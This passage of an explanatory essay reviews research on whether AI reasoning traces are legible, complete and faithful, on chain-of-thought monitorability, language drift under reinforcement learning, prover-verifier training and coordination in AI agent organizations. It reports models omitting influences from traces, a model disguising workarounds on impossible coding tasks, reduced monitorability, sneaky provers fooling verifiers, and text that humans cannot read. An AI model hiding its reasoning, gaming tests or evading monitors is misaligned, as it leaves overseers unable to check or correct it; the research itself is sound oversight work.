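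In these cases, developers use interpretability to find out why a model misbehaves and to question reassuring test results. Either could influence a decision to delay, restrict or stop a release, though none of these cases shows that happening. The developer would still make that decision. The warehouse manager gets the model after its release, and an audit for blackmail and planted bugs is unlikely to cover how the model groups her customers.

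## Can people follow a model's written reasoning, and does it say what the model computed?

The warehouse manager may not have access to the system's internal numbers, but she can perhaps read its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out a plan. The trace could serve as a common code because it is in English and neither side has to learn anything new. If it were also clear, complete and true, translating it would take little more than the time she needs to read it.

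Legibility, coverage and faithfulness are separate requirements. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow the text. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in it, and faithfulness is how far it reports what actually produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates legibility and coverage with a question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The model's final answer is 5 each time, and each trace is scored from 0 to 4 for legibility and again for coverage.

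| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same argument in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the full argument, then rejects it and arrives at 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The German trace has perfect coverage but fails on legibility. The third trace is perfectly legible but leaves out where the 25 came from. The last trace still gets full marks because coverage only requires the necessary reasoning to appear somewhere in the text.

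Neither score measures faithfulness. Suppose the model found the answer in a file, copied it and then wrote out the Pythagorean argument. The trace would still score 4 on both, although the model didn't use the argument to get the answer.

### Scores from an AI judge

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro use these scoring rules to grade traces from five models on hard benchmark questions. They chose hard questions because a model may not need its trace to answer an easy one, in which case the text could be a rationalization. To measure readability separately from ability, they graded only traces that led to correct answers, since a model tends to write confused text when a question is too hard for it.

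The five models scored between 97 and 100 percent of the maximum on legibility and between 95 and 99 percent on coverage. The judge still found that Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step while hiding that it was guessing, and that GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave an answer that its trace never mentioned.

The researchers tested the judge by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility to 50 percent or less, and removing reasoning steps lowered coverage. So the judge detects serious damage, but it may miss gaps that would stop a person. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's own ability determines which steps a trace can skip without lowering its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily fill in the step the manager is missing. When the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, Qwen3's legibility fell from 97 to 94 percent,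 though most other scores barely changed.

Two design choices also make the traces look easier to follow than an overseer would find them. She doesn't know in advance which plans are good, so she has to read the traces of bad ones too, and those are probably harder to follow. The scoring rules don't penalize length or detours, so a trace can get full marks for legibility even if nobody has time to read it.

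### What does a weaker reader gain?

An overseer usually knows less about the task than the model does. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studied this situation with small AI models as the readers. The researchers collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission puzzles. They showed a small model the beginning of a trace that had led to a correct answer, had it continue from there, and recorded whether it got the right answer. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings.

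The main score, called transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over these cutoff points. If the small model solves 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of problems after seeing one, two, three and four quarters of a trace, the score is 60 percent. If it solves 30 percent at each of the first three cutoffs and 90 percent at the last, the score is 45 percent, because most of the trace did not help. A trace could score well just by stating the answer early, but the ranking of models stayed similar when the researchers used only beginnings that did not yet contain the answer.

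Roytburg and colleagues state in their abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest. This roughly fits the two most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which came 11th and ninth on transfer utility. But the next most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, while the models' overall ranks on the two measures give only about −0.17, which is hardly distinguishable from zero with 12 models. So a stronger model isn't necessarily less legible to a weaker reader.

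Trace length is a better predictor of transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. Models that write more tend to help the weaker model more, but their traces take a human longer to read. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second on transfer utility, averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, and Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh, averaged 686. At three quarters of a word per token and 200 words a minute, an average trace from OpenReasoning-32B would take about 21 minutes to read, and one from Gemma-3-12B less than three. For 100 plans, the manager would need about 36 hours with the first model and about four with the second.

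The researchers also asked small models to judge whether a trace had reached a correct answer. In mathematics, the small models' warnings that a trace was wrong were much more often right when the trace came from a model with high transfer utility (a correlation of about 0.9). In graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length. They attribute this to missing knowledge, because a reader can recheck a line of algebra but not a chemical fact she never learned. The manager probably can't check a trace that relies on facts about customers that her reports don't contain, for the same reason.

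### What do human readers understand?

Studies that test people directly, rather than using small models as stand-ins, are less encouraging. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took traces for easy school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed substantially, they counted the deleted sentence as having mattered. They then showed 80 people 50 such cases, each with four candidate sentences, only one of which had mattered.

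People chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Nobody got more than 48 percent, and neither a technical education nor extra time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time. Readers scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent, below chance, on Qwen3's.

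One of the questions suggests why the test was so hard. The model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one candidate was an earlier sentence giving the same distance. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that phrase, the model went on to something else. Without the sentence about the distance, it could still find the 60 meters in the original problem. The test therefore measures what steers the next sentence, which can differ from what supports the conclusion, and an overseer mostly cares about the conclusion. The study shows that people shouldn't assume they can see which parts of a trace influenced what the model wrote next, but it doesn't show that they can't use traces to check an answer.

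Traces that are useful to models can also be unpleasant for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events, using different kinds of traces as examples. For three of the four models, DeepSeek-R1's original traces led to the highest accuracy. The researchers then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

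| Rating | Original R1 traces | Short summaries of them | Explanations written afterward | Traces built by a program from the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the model reasoned | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The program's traces were among the easiest to follow and among the least useful for training. In Emmons and colleagues' study, which used different questions, the AI judge gave DeepSeek-R1 99 percent for legibility. The two results are compatible because the judge ignored verbosity, while the human readers had to read through the extra words.

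The ratings record whether people felt they understood, but not whether they did. In the second row, people rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the original traces, although a summary of less than 100 words is made mainly by leaving things out. Roytburg and colleagues note that most commercial models provide only a summary of the trace. The manager would probably find such a summary clear and complete, and she could not see what was missing.

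### Does the trace mention what changed the answer?

Researchers cannot compare a trace with everything a model computed, so they usually test faithfulness by adding a known cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the trace counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint. For the manager's system, the hint could be a note in the file saying that a director wants a certain warehouse closed. The trace would fail the test if the system then picked that warehouse and wrote only about transport costs.

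*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hints. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't evidence that the model reported what influenced its answer.

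Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found acknowledgment rates from 40 to 90 percent. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged 54 percent of hints based on the user's opinion but only 36 percent of hints that appealed to consistency. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 88 percent of the traces but only 29 percent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of them. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer also has less room for such remarks.

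These percentages are rough. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points. A ten-point gap between two studies could therefore come from the classification method alone.

Researchers also dispute what the test measures. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They tested three small models whose traces failed the hint test at least 80 percent of the time. In many settings, replacing a failed trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, so in those cases the model was relying on the trace even though it omitted the hint.

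Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. If each trace has a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent traces mentions it is 88 percent. For hints about a professor's opinion, this rate reached almost 90 percent with 16 samples for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in the question's formatting or data tags. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

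They make a good case that the hint test is too narrow as a definition of faithfulness. That objection matters less for an overseer, who has to approve one plan on the basis of one trace. If the director's note decided which warehouse to close, a trace that omits the note misleads her, whether it is called unfaithful or incomplete. The more useful lesson for her is that she could run the system several times and check all the traces for influences missing from the first, although this would multiply her reading time and wouldn't reveal the kinds of influence that rarely appear in traces.

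### Why an incomplete trace can still be useful

The best argument for relying on traces is that a model has to use them for hard tasks. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it writes something. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results into the trace and build on them. Emmons and colleagues cite their own earlier work to support the conclusion that the trace is a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. If so, a model that needs many steps to plan something harmful would have to write some of them down.

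On this view, the hint tests are an unfavorable case because following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write it down. A model could leave most hints unmentioned and still reveal any scheme that required substantial reasoning.

An overseer can use such a trace mainly as a reason to reject a plan. Suppose 10 of the manager's 100 plans are bad, and the trace exposes the problem in 60 percent of the bad plans without ever raising a false alarm. She rejects six plans, and about 4 percent of the remaining 94 are bad. If traces expose only 25 percent of the bad plans, nearly 8 percent of the plans with clean traces are bad, not much below the original 10 percent. A trace that exposes a problem is strong evidence against the plan in both cases, but how much a clean trace should reassure her depends on the share of bad plans that traces expose.

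The argument from difficulty is also weaker for unfamiliar concepts than for hidden schemes. The system might need a long calculation to compare delivery routes, and that calculation would probably appear in the trace. But it might recognize in a single step that the brewery belongs with the hospitals, because training has already built that grouping into its layers. The grouping could then appear in the trace or be left out, and in either case the manager would have no reasoning to follow.

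Monitorability is the property that this argument depends on: how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect properties of the model's behavior. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, a trace can provide useful evidence for this even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of evaluations to measure it. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of evaluation:

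1. In intervention tests, the researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
2. In process tests, only a few routes lead to the right answer, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
3. In outcome tests, the monitor has to detect a property that the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

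*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the score as

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors with access to the model's trace did substantially better in these evaluations than monitors that had only its actions, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. This suggests that traces are worth reading even when they are incomplete. But the monitor in OpenAI's latest tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, a very capable model, so the scores don't measure how much a person would notice.

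### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Another weakness of the argument from difficulty is that a task's difficulty depends on the model. A task that once required pages of reasoning may later require none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

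Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. It largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in the trace seemed independent of that opinion, much as in the hint tests. Wording was a smaller problem. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as getting around a constraint.

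Astra can also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks a model can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this mode to customers, but the finding shows that models need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks. Training is part of the reason traces get shorter or harder to read.

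Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that saw both the trace and the actions generally did worse. The actions-only monitors improved in some cases because Astra's final answers acknowledged influences more openly, and in one test because Astra hid its violation less skillfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so it could probably evade a monitor only on tasks that need little written reasoning.

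OpenAI also stresses that Astra behaved better than its predecessor in alignment tests, and that OpenAI's concerns rest largely on tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. But Astra's traces were also shorter and less informative when nobody had asked it to hide anything, so the second point is only partly reassuring. Explanations are less useful when a system is known to be well aligned, but reading traces is one way a company finds out whether it is. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make its current monitors much less able to detect many kinds of misbehavior.

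## Does training make a model's language harder for people to read?

Developers train reasoning models partly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is right, training makes everything the model wrote more likely, including any odd wording. Nothing in this process checks whether a person could follow the trace. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy worked examples word by word, so training discourages wording that the examples lack.

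A developer may also reward brevity. Suppose the warehouse system can work out a plan in 200 ordinary words or in 60 words of private shorthand, and 80 percent of its plans are good either way. If the developer rewards only good plans, neither style has an advantage. If each good plan earns 1 point and the developer subtracts 0.0005 per word, ordinary English averages 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and the shorthand averages 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. The shorthand would still score higher, at 0.72, if only 75 percent of its plans were good.

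If a firm pays a unit only for results, the unit likewise develops short names for the events it deals with most, like the pair of students who shortened a long description to "PowerPoint". But the unit's members still have to understand each other and train newcomers. The main reader of a model's trace is the model itself, which continues from its own text. The code therefore only has to suit the model, and an overseer's difficulty in reading it doesn't affect the score.

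### What the drift theorems prove

Language drift is the movement of a model's language away from ordinary human usage during training. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, a preprint dated October 2, study it mathematically. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the kind of training described above.) Let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that people respond to a prompt *x* with trace *z* and answer *y*, and let *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the model's probability. The drift is the average over prompts of

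Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*)].

Suppose a model writes like a person one time in ten and otherwise writes things that almost no one would. It gives each human text a tenth of its usual probability, so its drift is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it writes like a person one time in 100, the drift is about 4.6.

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward depends only on

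*π*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *π*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *π*(*z* | *x*),

the total probability of the right answer over all traces. Sullivan and Koller assume that texts have a maximum length and that people and models give every possible text some probability, however small. They then prove three results:

1. Reinforcement learning sets no limit on drift. A model can move towards traces that people would almost never write while its reward keeps rising.
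2. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because a model that gave almost no probability to the examples would score very badly. The limit may be high if the examples themselves are unlike ordinary language.
3. For any cap on drift, some model with more drift earns a higher expected reward.

The third result matters most for oversight, and Sullivan and Koller conclude from it that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing. In their proof, the best possible model always gives the most likely right answer, so it gives every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give other answers, which makes this model's drift infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model under the cap raises the reward. No model under the cap has a higher reward than the best one, so the mixture's drift must exceed the cap.

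However, this proof concerns wrong answers that the model stops giving, not words that people can't read. Suppose people get a question right with probability *h*, and a model gets it right with probability *p*. For each answer, the model writes exactly what people who gave that answer would write. Its drift is then

*h* ln(*h*/*p*) + (1 − *h*) ln[(1 − *h*)/(1 − *p*)].

If people are right 90 percent of the time and the model 99 percent, the drift is 0.14. At 99.9 percent it is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100 percent, even though every trace could have come from a person. Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept people's mistaken traces on a hard task but attached right answers to them, the meaning of the traces would have changed. This is true, but a model could instead write more of the correct traces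 that only a few people would write.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. In the example, capping drift at 0.14 lowers the model's highest possible accuracy by only one percentage point, to 99 percent. If people were right only 1 percent of the time, the same cap would limit the model to about 17 percent. So a cap of this kind would reduce accuracy most on the tasks where people most need help. A developer that restricted only the wording of traces, and not the answers, might lose much less accuracy in both cases.

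### Experiments on small models

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, running each method five times per model. They measured legibility much as Roytburg and colleagues did, with three other small models guessing the answer from partial traces, without the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative difference means that traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. Only the signs and relative sizes of the differences are easy to interpret.

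| Model | Right before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Difference in legibility | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first column counts a question as correct if either the first or the last answer was correct, because the untrained models often went on to answer further questions they had made up. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and they were the only models whose traces became less legible after reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller take this as evidence that drift is a side effect of learning unfamiliar tasks.

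This explanation is plausible, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for it, since Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability. The comparison is also with models fine-tuned on human solutions, not with the models before training, so some of the difference may arise because fine-tuning made traces clearer.

The drift in these models was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 less a 30 percent discount, and the $100 appears in Llama's trace as "the total cost of the dog". The final answer, $70, is still correct. Someone reading only the trace would probably think somebody had bought a dog, much as the Air Force and the Army read "aircraft" differently.

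In a further test, the readers were other copies of the same model, trained in the same way but with a different random seed. For Llama and Gemma, the copies trained by reinforcement learning followed each other's traces less well than the fine-tuned copies did. Each reinforcement learning run seems to have changed the model's language in a different way. If this also happens in large models, an overseer who has learned to read one version of a system may have to learn again for the next.

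### How often do deployed models become unreadable?

Examples from commercial models range from jargon to gibberish. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. Users have built translators for this style. An example of gibberish comes from OpenAI's GPT-5, whose reasoning in an evaluation by the testing organization METR included the line "Ear illusions."

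The best-known systematic evidence is weaker than it first looked. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had an AI judge look for meaningless text in the traces of several reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1, the average illegibility score was 4.3, and 29 percent of traces scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a later research note, repeated the DeepSeek-R1 test with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average fell to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5.

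The model also answered 41 percent of the science questions correctly with the second host, up from 37 percent with the first. On the questions that had produced the least legible traces, it got 48 percent wrong, down from 78 percent. This suggests that the first host had set the model up badly and that the bad setup, rather than training, caused the gibberish. Jose found the argument convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its conclusions. A commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* had also struggled to reproduce the result.

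Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's study in support of their theory, so the correction weakens their case too. It doesn't show that other models' traces are readable. The note describes traces from OpenAI's o3 as odd from the start and often unintelligible later on. Jose still thinks models make some use of illegible passages, since removing them lowered performance. But there is no reliable figure for how common such passages are, and OpenAI found that missing text was a bigger problem than wording in GPT-6 Astra's traces.

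### Text that only models can read

Training may not have pushed most models far from human language yet, but they can already use text that people can't. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents for another model and to ignore human readers. The compressed texts mix languages, abbreviations, mathematical symbols and emoji. In one court judgment, Greek letters stand for the parties and a small house stands for the disputed apartment.

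At best, the compressed text was 27.9 percent of the original length and preserved 99.5 percent of its meaning, which the researchers measured by how well a model could answer questions about it. In a small test with ten passages, university students did worse on the compressed versions than on the originals and found them harder, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. The students had no chance to practice, so the test doesn't show whether people could learn to read such text.

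Other models could often read the compressed text without practice, but how well they did depended heavily on which model had written it. Claude answered 94.9 percent of questions correctly from the original texts and 94.4 percent from GPT-5.4's compressed versions. Gemini's accuracy dropped from 97 to 77 percent when it read text compressed by Kimi, a Chinese model.

Compressing documents can also make the models that read them reason for longer. A DeepSeek model wrote an average of 473 tokens of reasoning per question with the original documents and 2,493 with Kimi's compressed versions. GPT-5.4, reading its own more cautious compressions, went only from 59 to 65. On another set of documents, some models reasoned less with the compressed versions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reasoning gets longer when compression makes the evidence harder to find, and they saw similar increases with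 readable summaries. The added reasoning resembles the diagnosis cost in Crémer and colleagues' theory, except that here a model does the work.

Giving up readability doesn't always improve performance much. In a test of memory for long conversations, compressed notes averaged 1,382 tokens per question and led to 62.5 percent correct answers. Ordinary summaries in plain English averaged 1,366 tokens and led to 61.1 percent, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. The researchers had asked for unreadable text, so their results show that models can work without human language, but not that training will lead them to stop using it.

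### What readable reasoning costs in accuracy

DeepSeek encountered this problem early, when its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces. The company added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of this reward on a smaller model, whose language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left results in mathematics about the same and made results in coding slightly worse. However, it only ensured a single language, and a trace entirely in English can still be hard to follow.

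*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a small model that was supposed to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the reward for doing so, accuracy went up, but the model answered every question in English, so people who read no English could not read the more accurate answers.

Making reasoning easy to check is more ambitious than keeping it in one language. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model at OpenAI only to get grade-school mathematics right. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did so more slowly and less accurately as training went on.

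The researchers then trained the model, which they called the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.

The sneaky role matters because a verifier trained only on honest mistakes would be easy to fool. Over several rounds, people got better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. By the end, people found these solutions as easy to check as those from before training, and the model was substantially more accurate. They also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method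 produces both clearer explanations and more convincing false ones, so a developer has to be sure which role its model is playing.

The verifier's relative size also mattered. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal, the prover was accurate but hard for people to follow. Training a model to satisfy a reader as capable as itself therefore gives it little incentive to be clear to a weaker one.

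*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable got about 60 percent of problems right, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Whether a checkable system is worth the lost accuracy depends on how well overseers catch mistakes and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the manager can't judge the more accurate system's plans and approves all 100 of them, so 80 good and 20 bad plans go ahead. With the checkable system, 40 of the 100 plans are bad, but she catches 80 percent of those, so 60 good plans and 8 bad ones go ahead. If a good plan adds 1 unit of value and a bad one removes *L* units, the checkable system is better when 60 − 8*L* is greater than 80 − 20*L*, or *L* is above about 1.7. If she caught less than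 half of the checkable system's bad plans, she would approve more bad plans than with the more accurate system.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier can check them, while keeping the same answers. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9 percent. A single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs got 22.3 percent, although Kim and Lee say this may be partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, but they observed that the solutions became shorter and better organized.

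The second model is a translator in Crémer and colleagues' sense. It appears to avoid most of the loss in accuracy, though it requires running another model. However, Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer, whatever the solver's reasons were. A clear argument for closing a warehouse would help the manager judge the plan, but it wouldn't show her that the solver had chosen the warehouse because of a director's note. She would need the original trace to see that, and the trace can still become harder to read under this method. The method also needs training problems with known answers, and for most business plans nobody knows the right answer in advance.

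### Who pays for readability?

Making a model's reasoning readable leaves the developer with a less accurate system, a greater need for computing, or both. Unreadable reasoning takes up more of the overseer's time. Suppose a readable trace saves a manager five minutes on each of 100 plans but lowers the number of good plans from 80 to 79. Her company gains more than eight hours of her time and loses one good plan, which may well be worthwhile. But the developer mainly sees that its system now scores a point lower than a rival's.

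Competition makes this worse if buyers compare systems by accuracy and price. They could pay more for readable traces, but most commercial models show them only a summary, so they can't easily tell which developer's traces are readable.

Developers have their own reason to keep traces readable, because they use the traces to monitor their models. But the monitor is often another AI model, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it might still work on text that people can't read. A developer could then continue monitoring its models while its customers' overseers could no longer follow the reasoning. A readability standard for all developers would remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping traces readable, provided that it required testing them on people with limited time.

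## What happens to communication when AI agents form organizations of their own?

The company could give its winter plan to a team of AI agents instead of a single system. One agent might study each warehouse while another combined the results. The agents would have to communicate with each other, and the warehouse manager could no longer look for the reasons for the plan in one reasoning trace. Developers already run very large teams. According to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from a group of about 10,000 agents working at once.

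### Why AI organizations might have no best size

Communication costs are one reason human firms stop growing. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask what would happen if AI agents didn't face the same costs. Their model separates competence, which is how good an organization's members are at its tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example, an organization with *m* members produces this much per member:

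*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*s* − 1),

where *L* is competence and *s* is coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the organization grows. If *s* is below 1, the last factor keeps shrinking, because each member has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per member is therefore highest when

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The best size is 6 when *s* is 0.75 and about 57 when *s* is 0.97. When *s* is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger organization always produces more per member. The formula doesn't include competence, so a team of highly capable agents should still stay small if they coordinate badly.

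Imas and colleagues give three reasons why people stay below 1: people have limited attention, they lose information when they summarize what they know for someone else, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model have identical weights and representations, can pass on their complete working state "without lossy translation", and can all pursue the same objective. In Arrow's terms, they would start with a common code that nobody had to learn, and would have less need to summarize.

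Imas and colleagues say that whether AI will reach the threshold is an empirical question, and they present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. The AI teams in the studies they cite fall far short of it. In one set of benchmarks, teams failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because of conflicts between agents, context lost in handovers and poor checking. In another study, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent, and uncoordinated groups amplified early errors up to 17.2 times. Both studies date from 2025, so newer models may do better. But in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still described coordination as difficult, because agents in training easily settle into working independently.

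The model includes people whose main skill is coordinating others, though it has no internal hierarchy and no human overseers. When AI is highly competent but coordinates poorly, these coordinators earn more than specialists. Some lose their jobs once AI passes the coordination threshold. An overseer whose job is mainly to keep AI agents working together would presumably be in the same position.

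### What one trained organization spends on coordination

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, provide the most detailed evidence on how such an organization communicates. They trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, to work as a chief agent that can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far. They share a message board and an archive, and any agent can read everything a teammate has read or written, word for word.

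Every agent gets the same reward, which depends on what the whole organization achieves before a deadline. The deadline gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. They get no direct reward for communicating, so communication helps only if it lets them get more done in the time available.

The researchers measured coordination as the share of working time that agents spent on actions such as posting messages, reading each other's traces, hiring and using the archive. On long tasks late in training, this share was 12 percent for organizations allowed one specialist, 27 percent for those allowed four and 30 percent for those allowed eight.

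The researchers compared this growth with two simple models. Suppose each link between two agents takes a fraction *c* of each one's time. If all *n* agents talk to each other, each has *n* − 1 links and spends *c*(*n* − 1) of its time on them. A reporting tree has *n* − 1 links in total, and each takes up two agents' time, so the average agent spends 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n* of its time on links. They fitted *c* separately for each model. The last column follows from their value of 0.048.

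| Agents, including the chief | Measured share | Reporting tree | Everyone connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| 9 | 29.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% |

The tree model explains most of the variation (an R² of 0.88), while the fully connected model predicts less accurately than the average alone (−0.43). The difference matters most for larger organizations. With 100 agents, the tree formula gives 32 percent and the fully connected formula gives 475 percent, which is impossible, but nobody has tested either formula at that size with these agents. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also depends on counting use of the archive as coordination.

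These agents had most of what Imas and colleagues say could remove the limit on size: identical weights, a common objective and access to each other's complete work. Coordination still took almost a third of their time, because even agents that can copy information without loss have to choose whose work to look at, think about it and reply.

Larger teams weren't always better either. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the score rose from 24 percent for a single agent to 45 percent with up to four specialists, then fell to 39 percent with up to eight. On a hard programming benchmark, two specialists did best and eight did worse than a single agent. Lines of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so doubling the specialists added about a third more code. Many of the tasks had a fixed goal, though, which limits how much code is useful. These results are weak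 evidence about the threshold, because the model is well behind the best available and had only 200 steps of training.

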